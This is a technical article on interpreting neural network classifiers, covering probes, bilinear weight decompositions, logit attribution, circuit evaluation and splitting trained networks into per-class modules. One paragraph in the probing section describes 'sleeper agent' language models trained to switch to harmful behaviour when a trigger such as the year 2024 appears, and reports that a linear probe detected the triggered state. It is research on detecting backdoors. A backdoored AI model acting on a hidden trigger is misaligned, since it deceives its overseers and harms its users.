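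Accuracy is a poor measure here. With a thousand equally common classes, a probe that always outputs "no" is right 99.9% of the time. The AUC is a better measure. It is the chance that a random positive example gets a higher score than a random negative one, so 0.5 is no better than guessing. But the AUC also depends on the mix of classes among the negative examples. If 99% of them are trucks and 1% are lynxes, a cat probe that detects only fur has an AUC of 0.995, although it can't distinguish a cat from a lynx.

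A softmax probe fits the weights of all the classes together, using cross-entropy. It can find information that one-versus-rest probes miss. Suppose a layer has a single unit, whose activation is -1 for cats, 0 for bobcats and 1 for lynxes. A softmax probe can classify all three correctly with the logits -4h - 2, 0 and 4h - 2:

| Animal | Activation h | Cat logit | Bobcat logit | Lynx logit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
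| Cat | -1 | 2 | 0 | -6 |
| Bobcat | 0 | -2 | 0 | -2 |
| Lynx | 1 | -6 | 0 | 2 |

A linear one-versus-rest probe for bobcat fails because its score can only rise or fall steadily with h, and the bobcats are in the middle. If the three animals are equally common, its best fit ignores the activation and outputs 1/3 for every image. A researcher who saw only this probe would conclude that the layer contains nothing about bobcats. The softmax probe's bobcat weight is also zero, so reading that weight alone would lead to the same mistake. Layers with hundreds of units have more room to separate each class from the rest, so this failure is probably rarer in large networks.

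With two classes, both kinds of probe reduce to one logistic classifier. In *Dissecting Jet-Tagger Through Mechanistic Interpretability*, Rai and Ganguly (2026) studied a small two-class transformer that distinguishes sprays of particles produced by top quarks from background. They used the logit lens, which applies the network's own final classification head to earlier layers. The results suggested that the classification emerged in a single step near the end. But probes trained separately on each layer already had an AUC of about 0.97 in the earlier layers. The information was already there in a form the final head could not use, and the late step mostly converted it into a form the head could use.

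### Information that the network does not use

A successful probe shows that a layer contains information, but later layers may not use it. Barez and colleagues give the example of information left over from earlier processing. They also warn that a probe may detect something that only correlates with the property, or that a complex probe may compute the property itself. One check is to train the same probe on random labels. If it is almost as accurate on those, its accuracy on the real labels is little evidence of what the layer contains.

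Softmax can also leave information unused. If a photograph's sharpness raises every class's logit equally, a probe may be able to read sharpness from the final hidden layer, but removing that information doesn't change any class's probability.

Amnesic probing tests whether the network uses the information by removing it. If w is the direction that a linear probe found, the method subtracts the part of the activations that lies along it:

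h' = h - ((h · w) / (w · w)) w

The researcher then runs the rest of the network on h' and measures what changes. Removing fur from the toy image lowers the cat logit from 3 to 1 and the lynx logit from 5 to 3. The margin between them stays at 2, but both fall relative to the truck logit. Whether the classifier "uses" fur therefore depends on which classes the researcher compares.

Barez and colleagues add that unchanged behaviour after information is removed doesn't prove that the network ignored that information, since there may be a second copy elsewhere. The removal can also damage other information. They recommend using probes mainly to generate hypotheses to test with interventions.

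Whether the network uses the information may not matter for monitoring. Barez and colleagues describe work on "sleeper agents", language models trained to switch to harmful behaviour when a trigger appears, such as the year 2024 in the prompt. A simple linear detector identified the triggered state with an AUC above 0.99, although its training data contained neither the trigger nor the harmful behaviour.

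### Eigenvectors of a class

A probe adds new weights to a network. Reading the network's own weights is harder, because ordinary layers pass each weighted sum through a nonlinear function such as a ReLU. Pearce, Dooms and colleagues (2024), in *Bilinear MLPs Enable Weight-Based Mechanistic Interpretability*, avoid this by changing the architecture. Each unit in a bilinear layer multiplies two weighted sums of the input, (w_a · x)(v_a · x). If a linear classification head follows, every logit is a weighted sum of products of pairs of inputs:

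z_k = x^T Q_k x = Σ_i Σ_j Q_k(i, j) x_i x_j

The matrix Q_k comes directly from the weights, without any data. It can always be symmetric, because x_i x_j and x_j x_i are the same product. A symmetric matrix has perpendicular eigenvectors v_i with real eigenvalues λ_i, which turn the logit into a sum of separate terms:

z_k = λ_1 (v_1 · x)² + λ_2 (v_2 · x)² + ...

Each eigenvector is an input pattern. An image that matches the pattern raises the class's logit if the eigenvalue is positive and lowers it if the eigenvalue is negative. Because the match is squared, an image that matches the opposite of the pattern has the same effect, while an image that partly matches both has little effect.

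Pearce and colleagues trained networks with one bilinear layer on MNIST (handwritten digits) and Fashion-MNIST (pictures of clothing). For each digit, only a small fraction of the 512 eigenvalues were large. For "5", the two strongest positive patterns detected the horizontal top stroke at different positions, and the next two detected the bottom of the digit. Negative patterns included an upward curve at the top right, where a 5 should have a horizontal stroke. The clothing patterns detected edges, for instance around the gap between trouser legs.

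The patterns were also consistent across training runs, with a cosine similarity of 0.8 to 0.9 between top eigenvectors, where 1 means identical. An earlier paper, *Weight-based Decomposition* (Pearce, Dooms and Rigg, 2024), reports that keeping ten eigenvectors per digit in a network with 300 dimensions lowered accuracy by less than 1%. The later paper reports a loss of 0.01% with a handful of eigenvectors.

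The patterns also predicted the network's behaviour. Pearce and colleagues used an eigenvector for "3" to build a mask without running the network. Adding this mask to images of other digits caused more errors than adding a shuffled version, and the network classified them as 3 more often. Patterns for different digits overlap, so an input that matches one can activate several. The researchers corrected for this overlap, and the resulting mask no longer looked like a 3.

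### When the decisive pattern belongs to another class

Eigenvectors describe a logit completely, but a logit does not describe a choice. Suppose a network has two inputs and two classes, with these matrices:

Q_1 = diag(2, 0), so z_1 = 2x_1²

Q_2 = diag(2, -1), so z_2 = 2x_1² - x_2²

Class 1 has only one active pattern, the first input. But the margin is z_1 - z_2 = x_2², which depends only on the second input:

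| Input (x_1, x_2) | Class 1 logit | Class 2 logit | Probability of class 1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| (3, 0) | 18 | 18 | 0.50 |
| (0, 2) | 0 | -4 | 0.98 |
| (3, 2) | 18 | 14 | 0.98 |

The classifier can score both classes equally on an input that strongly matches class 1's pattern, and can give class 1 a probability near 1 on an input that doesn't match the pattern at all. If we kept only each class's largest eigenvalue, both matrices would become diag(2, 0), and the classifier could no longer distinguish the classes.

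This is another case of shift invariance, since adding the same matrix to every Q_k leaves all predictions unchanged but can change the eigenvectors. For example, adding diag(0, 5) to both matrices makes the second input the top pattern for both classes. The similarity across training runs does not rule this out, because the runs used the same training procedure, including weight decay, which favours small weights. The truncation test also does not show that one class's patterns are enough, because the truncated network still compared all ten digits.

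The digit networks provide milder examples. In the earlier paper, the three images that most strongly activated the top positive eigenvector for "1" were all 4s. The strongest negative eigenvector detected a horizontal line across the middle, which probably cancels the effect for 4s. In the later paper, a badly drawn 5 activated the positive patterns for 5, 6 and 8 about equally. The network still classified it correctly because the negative patterns lowered the logit for 5 much less than the other logits.

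Pearce and colleagues address the problem in some cases but not in their main digit analysis. For a network that sorts images into "true" and "false", they decompose the difference between the two outputs, which they call "the only meaningful direction before the softmax". One eigenvector of that difference was enough to do the task. In the example above, taking the difference gives Q_1 - Q_2 = diag(0, 1), which correctly identifies the second input. In the earlier paper, they found that the patterns for the word "swim" in a small language model included grammatical features that fit any verb, so they subtracted the average output direction of nine other verbs, such as "run" and "climb". For the ten digits, however, they decompose each class's logit separately.

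### Decomposing all the outputs together

Pearce and colleagues also tried a decomposition that covers all the classes together. They flattened each Q_k into one row of a table and applied singular value decomposition, which breaks the table into components ordered by size. Each component has an interaction matrix for the inputs and an effect on each class. For MNIST, the largest component roughly separated digits with a strong vertical line (1, 4 and 7) from those with a strong horizontal one, especially 5. They found the results no easier to interpret than the digit-by-digit patterns, but expect the method to become more useful with more classes.

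This retains the comparison, but the largest component may not be the one that separates the classes. In the two-class example, the largest component affects the two logits by 0.66 and 0.75 times its size, so it mostly moves them together. The smaller one affects them by 0.75 and -0.66 times its size, so it accounts for most of the difference between them. Subtracting the average of the two matrices beforehand leaves diag(0, 0.5) and diag(0, -0.5), whose only component is the second input. With many classes, this average would again count every rival equally, however implausible.

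Bilinear analysis has spread slowly beyond small networks. *Preserving Bilinear Weight Spectra with a Signed and Shrunk Quadratic Activation Function* (2025) reports similar class patterns on MNIST and Fashion-MNIST with a different activation function. *Compositionality Unlocks Deep Interpretable Models* (2025) extends the approach to a three-layer network that classifies photographed house numbers with about 85% accuracy, and removes about 70% of the network's internal dimensions without reducing accuracy.

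The survey *Tensor Methods for Language Models* (2026) states that most deployed language models still use layers with a nonlinear gate, to which the decomposition does not apply. It also states that a bilinear version requires training from scratch, which seems too strong, because Pearce and colleagues fine-tuned a pretrained model with 1.1 billion parameters while gradually removing the gate. Its final loss was about 0.05 higher than that of a model fine-tuned with the gate.

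### Dividing a logit among components

Transformers, the networks behind current language models, have a structure that makes one kind of reading easy. Each attention head, which moves information between positions in the text, adds a vector to a running total called the residual stream. So does each MLP, a block that processes one position at a time. At the end, the network rescales the total and multiplies it by one weight vector per token (a word or word fragment) to get the logits. Direct logit attribution uses this sum to give each component c its share of the logit of token y:

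contribution of c = (w_y · c) / ρ

Here w_y is the token's weight vector, including any fixed scaling, and ρ is the overall size by which the network divides the total. The shares add up to the logit. But ρ depends on all the components, so the method must either hold ρ fixed, as *Sparse Readout Prism* (2026) does, or ignore the rescaling, as the simpler formula in *Steering Instruction Hierarchies at Inference Time* (2026) does.

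Some researchers still apply this to a single token. *Semantic Gravity Wells* (2026) studies prompts that forbid a language model to use a certain word. When the model used the word anyway, the MLPs contributed 12.4 to the word's logit and attention contributed -0.8. When the model obeyed, the figures were 9.7 and -1.2. The total was about 3 higher when the model used the word, which fits the outcomes. But if the same layers had raised every token's logit by 3, these figures would be the same and the predictions would not change.

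Researchers therefore usually study the margin between two tokens, the difference between their log-probabilities, which such a shift does not change. Each component's contribution to the margin between tokens i and j is its vector multiplied by (w_i - w_j) / ρ. Researchers can instead subtract the average weight vector of the whole vocabulary from w_y. *Every Component Is a Lookup* (2026) does this for single tokens and notes that it is unnecessary for margins. Most tokens in a vocabulary of tens of thousands are implausible in any given sentence, so this average is usually a weak comparison.

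The best-known use of margins is in the indirect-object task, which Kevin Wang and colleagues introduced in a 2022 study of GPT-2 small, an early language model. A typical prompt is "When John and Mary went to the shops, John gave the bag to", and the correct next word is "Mary". The margin between "Mary" and "John" isolates the step in which the model selects the name to repeat.

Florencio and Barton (2025) repeated the analysis in *Mechanistic Interpretability in the Presence of Architectural Obfuscation*. A few attention heads produced most of the margin, with heads 6 and 9 in layer 9 contributing most in favour of the correct name. Head 7 in layer 10 and head 10 in layer 11 reduced the margin. Florencio and Barton suggest that these opposing heads may reflect overfitting, but a negative contribution to one margin is weak evidence that a head is harmful.

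### A current example

Gao and Gao (2026), in *A Circuit for In-Context Learning*, studied how language models with three to four billion parameters learn new labels from a prompt. The prompt lists twelve sentences, each followed by an invented label such as "foo" or "bar", and the model must label a thirteenth. In Qwen3-4B, the average margin between the correct and incorrect label was 0.68 nats, which makes the correct one about twice as probable. They divided this margin among the components, and also divided the change that followed when they replaced the last sentence with one of the other class:

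| Components | Contribution to the margin | Change with the other class |
|---|---|---|
| Attention in layers 30–35 | 0.66 | -1.12 |
| Attention in layers 21–29 | 0.14 | -0.36 |
| Late MLPs | -0.11 | 0.25 |
| Whole model | 0.68 | -1.33 |

The direct contributions matched the model's actual margin with an average error of 0.045 nats, but they leave out the effects a component has through later components. Gao and Gao identified "reader" heads that look up the labels of matching examples. Replacing the outputs of twenty readers with their averages lowered the margin by 0.74 nats, nearly all of it, although the readers contribute little to it directly. They collect the label, and later heads turn it into logits. Direct attribution therefore assigns most of the margin to the last components in the chain, and would do so even if it included more classes.

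Gao and Gao also found about two dozen heads that lower the logit of the most recently seen label. Disabling them raised the average margin by 1.39 nats, nearly tripling it, but also made the model favour whichever label came last. These heads therefore make the answers less dependent on the order of the examples. The opposing heads in GPT-2 may have a similar role, although the task and model are different.

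### What a two-token margin misses

A margin ignores every component that raises or lowers both tokens equally. Suppose that head A raises the logits of all names, head B recognises the correct name, and the rest of the model favours "the":

| Component | Mary | John | the |
|---|---|---|---|
| Head A | 4 | 4 | 0 |
| Head B | 2 | 0 | 0 |
| Rest of the model | 0 | 0 | 5 |
| Logit | 6 | 4 | 5 |

If these were the only tokens, "Mary" would have a probability of 0.67. Without head A, that probability would be 0.05 and the model would choose "the". The margin between "Mary" and "John" is 2 in both cases, so an analysis of that margin attributes no effect to head A.

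Real models also give answers outside the pair. Gao and Gao tested prompts with four examples in which every label appeared only once. Qwen3-4B answered with one of the labels in 10% of cases and Llama-3.2-3B in 67%. In the other cases, one could still calculate a margin between two labels, but it would compare answers the model did not give. Gao and Gao traced part of this behaviour to a signal that indicates whether any label has repeated, which they first suspected because accuracy depended on repetition. Without the signal, the components that read it attend to the beginning of the prompt and favour no label.

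When a model has only two possible outputs, the margin between them leaves nothing out. *Transformers Learn the Mestre-Nagao Heuristic* (2026) uses this margin to study models that sort elliptic curves into two groups. When there are more outputs, researchers can read a component's effect on all of them. *Transformers Linearly Represent Highly Structured World Models* (2026) does this for a model that solves Sudoku puzzles. Its maps show attention heads that lower the logits of digits already present in a column and slightly raise the logits of the same digits in neighbouring columns. A margin between two digits would show only a small part of this pattern.

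For large vocabularies, one can compare a token with a weighted group of rivals. *Sparse Readout Prism* allows any weights that sum to zero, which removes the shared shift. Weighting the rivals by their softmax shares, as in contrastive maps, gives "John" 0.27 and "the" 0.73 in the example. Head A's contribution is then 4 - 0.27 × 4 = 2.92, so it now shows up in the comparison. This is an approximation, because removing a component also changes the shares. Removing head A entirely would lower the log-odds of "Mary" by 3.69.

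### Scores that rank the worse circuit higher

Once researchers know which components matter, they often try to isolate a circuit, a small subset of components and connections that reproduces a behaviour. To test a circuit, they replace the signals on every excluded connection and compare the circuit's outputs with the intact model's. The comparison can cover two answers or the whole vocabulary, and one might expect scores that cover more classes to be more reliable.

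In *Are We Recovering Mechanisms?*, Geng, Zhang and colleagues (2026) tested whether such scores identify the better of two circuits. They compared circuits of equal size, so that neither had the advantage of keeping more of the network. They defined the better circuit as the one whose answers on new prompts more often matched the intact model's. For one task, which involved comparing years, they instead counted how often the answers were valid. They considered a pair misranked if the worse circuit scored better on a separate set of prompts.

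They made some circuits by randomly swapping components in known ones, and obtained others from four automatic discovery methods. The table gives the share of misranked pairs when the replacement signals came from other prompts:

| Score | What it compares | Edited circuits, 14 tasks | Discovered circuits, 4 language-model tasks |
|---|---|---|---|
| KL divergence | Full output distributions | 3.7% | 18.0% |
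| Logit difference | Average logits of correct and incorrect options | 6.1% | 16.4% |
| Probability difference | Total probabilities of correct and incorrect options | 5.2% | 17.6% |

The full-distribution score did best on edited circuits but slightly worse than the other two scores on discovered ones. For discovered circuits in the language-model tasks, all three scores ranked the worse circuit higher in 1,354 of 15,948 comparisons, or about 8%, across three ways of replacing signals. In 144 of these, the higher-ranked circuit did at least five percentage points worse on new prompts.

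Some disagreement is unavoidable, because a small change in probabilities can flip an answer and a large one can leave it unchanged. But Geng and colleagues found that the replacement signals also affect the disagreement, because the retained components still receive input from the excluded connections and compute something different when those signals are replaced. In the task with years, the misranking rate of KL divergence for the same edited circuits rose from 4.4% with signals taken from other prompts to 53.4% with zeros.

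To test this explanation, they selected 100 pairs of circuits that KL divergence misranked on two separate sets of prompts. They then restored the intact model's signals on some of the excluded connections, without changing the circuits. In 96 cases, some restoration made the score favour the better circuit on both sets. In 60 cases, restoring about 5% of the eligible groups of connections was enough.

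This is good evidence that the altered signals contribute to the errors. It does not show that they cause 96% of all misrankings, because the cases were selected and the search tried up to 50 restorations for each. Restored signals can also supply information that the circuit would not compute on its own. The measure of which circuit is better also relies on replaced signals, so it compares behaviour under one particular intervention and cannot establish which circuit is the true mechanism.

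Scoring every class cannot correct the altered signals. If a retained head normally adds to a signal from an excluded head, replacing that signal changes the result before the network computes any logits. A full distribution would show the effect on every token, but it would still come from a computation that the intact network did not perform.

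## Can a trained network be split into one binary classifier per class?

If a network used separate parts to recognise each class, one could extract a subnetwork for each class, use it to classify inputs as belonging to that class or not, and combine the outputs into a classifier that works like the original. Software engineering researchers have tried this since about 2020, mainly so that developers can reuse or replace the subnetwork for one class, which they call a module. Their experiments are the most direct test of the per-class view, but a split can succeed even if the original network never computed its classes separately.

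### Keeping the units that a class activates

The simplest procedure runs images of a class through the network and keeps the units that respond. Pan and Rajan (2021), in *Decomposing Convolutional Neural Networks into Reusable and Replaceable Modules*, did this for ResNets in four steps:

1. Remove every unit whose output is zero or negative for all the training images of the class. A single positive response is enough to keep a unit.
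2. Run an equal number of images from the rival classes and restore some of the removed units. Without this step, the module would accept every image. With 200 classes and 1,000 images of the target class, it uses five images of each rival.
3. Merge the rivals' outputs into one by averaging their weights. The module then has one output for its class and one for everything else.
4. Remove units that contribute only to the output for everything else.

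A unit that several classes activate ends up in each of their modules. To classify a new image, all the modules run and vote.

For the toy image, the cat module compares the cat logit of 3 with the average of its rivals' logits, 2.5, and outputs yes. The lynx module compares 5 with 1.5 and also outputs yes, while the truck module compares 0 with 4 and outputs no. Lynx wins if the vote goes to the largest margin. This always matches the original network's choice as long as the modules keep every unit, because:

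z_k - (average of the rivals' logits) = K / (K - 1) × (z_k - average of all logits)

The right-hand side ranks the classes exactly as the original logits do. K full copies of the network would therefore get a perfect score on the recombination test, so a high score means little unless the modules are small and different from one another.

The table shows some of Pan and Rajan's results. The Jaccard index divides what two networks share by everything that either contains, so a value of 1 means a module is identical to the original network.

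| Network and dataset | Original accuracy | Recombined accuracy | Jaccard index, module and original |
|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-20, CIFAR-10 | 87.1% | 87.0% | 0.75 |
| ResNet-32, CIFAR-10 | 85.3% | 78.6% | 0.51 |
| ResNet-56, CIFAR-10 | 86.7% | 84.5% | 0.41 |
| ResNet-20, CIFAR-100 | 46.3% | 45.6% | 0.63 |
| ResNet-20, 200 ImageNet classes | 33.2% | 32.6% | 0.75 |

Over nine combinations of network and dataset, recombining the modules lowered accuracy by an average of 1.8 percentage points, and the average index was 0.63. The modules were therefore closer to trimmed copies of the network than to separate parts of it. In another version of the method, the index for ResNet-32 on the ImageNet classes was only 0.33, and accuracy fell from 31.8% to 21.0%.

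Copying shared units also changes how the system works, so it can respond differently to an intervention even if the split leaves its predictions unchanged. The toy network computes fur once and uses it for both cat and lynx. After the split, each module has its own fur detector. Damaging the original detector would affect both classes, but damaging the cat module's copy would affect only cat.

### Learning a mask and a new output

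One can also search for a subnetwork that recognizes a single class, instead of counting activations. Kingetsu, Kobayashi and Suzuki (2021), in *Neural Network Module Decomposition and Recomposition*, froze the network's weights and gave each weight a score for each class. Training adjusts the scores, and each class's module keeps only the weights with the highest scores, for example the top 10%. An added layer converts all the masked network's logits, including those for the other classes, into one yes-or-no answer. The predicted class is the one whose module outputs yes with the highest confidence.

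Kingetsu and colleagues wanted modules to share weights, because this makes the recombined network smaller. They added a penalty that pulls each class's scores towards the average over all classes. On small fully connected networks for MNIST, recombined accuracy was 95.9% to 96.8%, and the Jaccard index between modules was 0.60 to 0.71. An earlier method by Pan and Rajan had an index of 0.43 to 0.65, usually with similar accuracy.

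The amount of sharing depended heavily on the penalty. In one network, where each module kept 10% of the weights, two modules together used 17.5% of the weights without the penalty or a shared starting point, and 12.2% with both. This implies that the modules shared 14% of their combined weights without these measures and 64% with them. Weaker penalties left the accuracy of single modules at about 99%. Overlap between learned modules therefore depends partly on how researchers search for them, so it cannot be treated as a measurement of the original network.

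Learning a mask can also create a classifier that the original network did not contain. Kingetsu and colleagues cite earlier work in which masks alone made networks with random weights perform a task. The original network may therefore not have used the subnetwork that a mask selects, just as it may not have used the information that a successful probe decodes.

They also tested each module on every digit, using equal numbers of images of that digit and of other digits. The module for "0" scored about 98% on its own digit and 44% to 45% on each of the others, which they take as evidence that each module can classify only one class. But any perfect detector of zeros would score 44.4% on the test for ones, because it would wrongly reject all the ones, which are half of the images, and correctly reject eight ninths of the rest. The result confirms that the modules learned to detect their assigned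 digits, but doesn't show how the original network did so.

Qi, Sun and colleagues (2023), in *Reusing Convolutional Neural Network Models through Modularization and Composition*, masked whole convolution kernels, the small filters that produce feature maps. They explain that the old output layer was trained on features from all the kernels, so when only the kernels for one class are left, it may give that class the highest score whatever the image shows. Their method, GradSplitter, therefore adds a small head to each class's module that converts the logits to a single sigmoid output. It trains all the masks and heads together on the full multiclass task, with a penalty on the number of kernels kept. A kernel useful for several classes can appear in several modules.

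| Network and dataset | Original accuracy | Recombined accuracy | Kernels kept per module |
|---|---|---|---|
| Plain network, CIFAR-10 | 89.8% | 88.9% | 41% |
| Residual network, CIFAR-10 | 90.4% | 89.1% | 41% |
| Plain network, house numbers | 95.4% | 95.7% | 35% |
| Residual network, house numbers | 95.1% | 94.7% | 30% |

Accuracy fell by 0.6 points on average, compared with 2.9 for an older method of theirs that searched for masks with a genetic algorithm and kept 57% of the kernels. These results are better than Pan and Rajan's, and the modules are smaller. But the heads learned to compete during the joint training, so rival classes influenced every module. The plain network for house numbers became more accurate after the split, so the recombined system must have changed some of the original network's predictions.

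### Training a network to split

Ordinary training does nothing to keep classes apart, so later methods built the separation into training. *Modularizing while Training* (2023) did this and produced modules with only 14.6% of the kernels. *DNN Modularization via Activation-Driven Training* (Ngo, Hassan and colleagues, 2024) introduced MODA, which adds three terms to the cross-entropy loss. One rewards similar activations for images of the same class, another rewards different activations for images of different classes, and the last penalises activation in general. After training, a module keeps the units that are active for at least 90% of its class's images. If a unit passes this threshold for several classes, each of their modules gets a copy.

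Ngo and colleagues report module size and overlap as percentages of the whole network's weights. Dividing the overlap by the size gives the approximate share of a module that also appears in another module:

| Network and dataset | Module size | Overlap of two modules | Share of a module also in the other |
|---|---|---|---|
| VGG16, CIFAR-10 | 2.7% | 1.4% | 52% |
| VGG16, CIFAR-100 | 5.9% | 3.4% | 58% |
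| ResNet18, CIFAR-10 | 8.1% | 5.5% | 68% |
| VGG16, 100 dog breeds | 7.9% | 7.4% | 94% |
| ResNet18, 100 dog breeds | 99.1% | 99.1% | 100% |

The 1.4% overlap is about half of each module. For the dog breeds, which look alike, nearly everything in a VGG16 module was shared, and each ResNet18 module was almost the entire network. Sharing also depended on depth. In VGG16 on CIFAR-10, the modules overlapped by more than 99% in the first three convolutional layers and by less than 0.15% in the last three. This fits the usual view that early layers detect edges and textures for all classes and later layers are more specialised, although MODA had trained the network to specialise.

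MODA hardly reduced accuracy. On VGG16 with CIFAR-10, recombined modules averaged 94.5% over tasks with two to ten of the classes, compared with 95.2% for an ordinary network. These averages include many easy tasks with few classes to tell apart. More importantly, Ngo and colleagues merge the modules into one network that includes each shared unit once, and apply a softmax to its logits. Recombining the modules for all the classes therefore restores the trained network without the units that no class activates often. The accuracy shows that those units are dispensable, but it does not test whether the modules work as independent yes-or-no classifiers.

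Splits that work with ten classes may fail with a hundred. Ngo and colleagues also ran GradSplitter on ordinary VGG16 networks. Its modules averaged 94.7% on the CIFAR-10 tasks, close to the original network, but only 47.3% on the CIFAR-100 tasks, where the original had 78.2%. *Modularizing while Training* scored lower in the same comparison, with 47.9% on CIFAR-10 and 6.8% on CIFAR-100, because its recombined models normally need further training.

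### Scores on different scales

Even if each module answers its own yes-or-no question accurately, the modules' margins may not be comparable. In the toy example, the margins were 0.5 for cat, 3.5 for lynx and -4 for truck. Multiplying the cat module's margins by 10 changes none of its yes-or-no answers, but it raises the margin for this image to 5, which changes the combined prediction from lynx to cat. Joint training, as in GradSplitter, discourages such mismatches because a badly scaled module causes errors in the combined prediction.

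The problem becomes obvious when modules come from different networks. Qi and colleagues observed that one network's outputs could always be larger than another's, so the class from the network with larger outputs would be chosen regardless of the image. They rescaled each imported module using the smallest and largest scores it gave to training images of its own class. Ngo and colleagues instead trained a small calibration layer that takes all the classes' logits as input and adjusts them together.

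The two solutions used the same modules and differed only in how they combined them. In each of 40 tests, a module from a stronger network replaced one class in a weak network. Calibration improved the replaced class more than simple rescaling did in 39 tests. Its average gain was 10 points for overfitted networks and 14 for underfitted ones, while rescaling gained less than 1 point for either. The calibration layer may also have corrected other faults in the weak networks, since accuracy on the remaining classes often improved too. Still, each module needed information about the others before their scores could be used together.

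### Testing the close decisions

The most demanding test so far dates from April 2026. Lee, Seong and colleagues (2026), in *On the Decompositionality of Neural Networks*, argue that accuracy on a test set is too weak a standard, because most test inputs are easy and two classifiers can agree on them while drawing different boundaries between classes. They therefore look at the 20% of inputs with the smallest margin between the top two logits. A split passes if it meets three conditions:

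- The recombined modules disagree with the original on at most 10% of these close cases, after an allowance for sampling error.
- No two modules have a Jaccard index above 0.5.
- Every module is at least 30% smaller than the original network.

The module for class k has two outputs: the logit for class k and the highest logit among the other classes. The recombined classifier picks the class whose module gives its own class the highest logit. Before any units are removed, its predictions are exactly those of the original network.

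Lee and colleagues decide what to remove by training a mask for each module while the weights stay frozen. The training data include inputs close to the boundaries between classes, so rival classes influence the selection from the start. The researchers make these inputs by altering an input until the predicted class changes, then repeatedly taking the midpoint between two versions with different predictions. The masks remove half of the units, and a unit can stay in several modules.

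They tested BERT-small, a language model, on two sets of texts, DBPedia-14 with 14 classes and AG News with four. Only DBPedia-14 passed:

| Dataset and method | Disagreement on close cases | Highest Jaccard index between modules |
|---|---|---|
| DBPedia-14, learned masks | 5.2% | 0.36 |
| AG News, learned masks | 21.3% | 0.40 |
| DBPedia-14, learned masks that start from the largest weights | 12.7% | 0.92 |
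| DBPedia-14, Wanda on single weights | 1.0% | 0.99 |
| DBPedia-14, Wanda on whole units | 38.0% | 0.99 |

Wanda, a standard method for shrinking networks, ranks weights by their size and the activity of their inputs. Removing individual weights with Wanda reproduced the original network's close decisions best, but the modules for all 14 classes were practically the same subnetwork. This is the clearest evidence that modules can recombine well without separate computation.

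For images, Lee and colleagues used ResNet-34 and DeiT-small, a vision transformer, on CIFAR-10. Neither model passed in any configuration. Masks that removed whole units separated the modules but changed too many close decisions. Removing single weights could preserve the decisions, but then the modules overlapped almost completely.

Lee and colleagues conclude that language transformers keep class information in sparse, class-specific components, while vision models spread it over shared features. This conclusion goes beyond the evidence, since BERT-small failed on one of its two datasets and the image networks were tested on only one. The language and vision models also differed in both architecture and type of data, so the experiment cannot show which of these explains the result.

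The successful split is also weaker evidence for class-specific modules than it seems. Two random halves of a network share a quarter of its units and together cover three quarters, so their expected Jaccard index is 1/3. The highest index on DBPedia-14, 0.36, is close to that. The masks may have found class-specific units, but the network may also be so redundant that many different halves can perform the same task. Using one class's mask for another class would help distinguish these explanations. If the swapped masks worked equally well, the modules would not be specific to their classes.

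### Errors and second choices

A split network can be as accurate as the original and still classify many images differently. The plain CIFAR-10 network that Qi and colleagues split was wrong on 10.2% of images before the split and 11.1% afterwards. If the errors overlapped as much as possible, the two classifiers could differ on as few as 0.9% of images. If the errors fell on entirely different images, the classifiers would differ on 21.3%. The accuracies alone are not enough to work out the actual figure.

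Lee and colleagues directly measured how often the modules disagreed with the original network, so their test also counts cases where the original was wrong and the modules did not repeat its error. They also report the total change in a table of how often each true class receives each predicted class. On the close cases of AG News, this total was 0.17. Each changed decision moves one case from one cell of the table to another, so with 21.3% of decisions changed, the total could have reached 0.43. Many changes evidently cancelled out, so a table of errors can look similar before and after the split even if many individual decisions have changed.

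Recombined classifiers can also work well when some modules are poor. On DBPedia-14, disagreement was 51% for the worst class but 5.2% overall. Lee and colleagues explain that the other modules can compensate when the classifier picks the highest score. Using the worst module alone to judge how the network treats that class would give a misleading picture of the close cases.

The main recombination tests did not check whether the network's second choice stayed the same. The closest measure is Pan and Rajan's top-5 accuracy, which fell by 0.85 points on average, but it only records whether the correct class is among the five highest-scoring, which is easy with ten classes. Suppose the original network ranks the toy image as lynx, cat, truck and the modules rank it as lynx, truck, cat. Both rankings count the same toward top-1 accuracy, but an explanation of why "lynx" beat "cat" could be correct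 for one and wrong for the other. The modules in the 2026 study output the logit of the strongest competing class, so researchers could compare second choices with little extra work.

The errors that masking causes can suggest which features classes share. *Are Neural Nets Modular?* (2020) used learned masks to look for features that only one class needs in a small CIFAR-10 network. Masking those features reduced performance by 40% to 60% for each class, which the paper attributes to heavy reliance on class-exclusive features. The network then confused airplanes with birds and ships, probably because all three often appear against a blue background. So even if a class has features of its own, the errors the network makes without them depend on the features that class shares with others.

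### Separate directions in shared units

Two computations can be separable even if no split of the network's units separates them. Suppose one computation depends on u and another on v, but the network stores u + v in one unit and u - v in the other. Both computations depend on both units, so no choice of units can separate them. But adding the two activations gives 2u and subtracting them gives 2v, so u and v can each be removed without affecting the other.

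Saha, Bergen and Khosla (2026), in *Neural networks are more modular than single neurons suggest*, searched for such hidden separations in recurrent networks, which process inputs step by step. They trained the networks on several cognitive tasks, then tested whether removing one part of the activations would impair one task and spare another, and whether removing a different part would do the reverse. For one pair of tasks in a network with tanh units, their index of selective damage was 0.00 when they removed individual units, 0.37 when they first rotated the activations, and 0.47 when they instead used a more flexible linear transformation.

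The image networks that Lee and colleagues could not split may therefore contain separable directions that masks over units and weights cannot isolate. Saha and colleagues found such directions in vision models for content and artistic style, but they tested them mainly by retrieving similar images, not by removing the directions and measuring the damage. Classes are harder to separate than content and style. A picture's style can change while its content stays the same, but cats and lynxes both have fur, so a direction that represents fur belongs to both classes.
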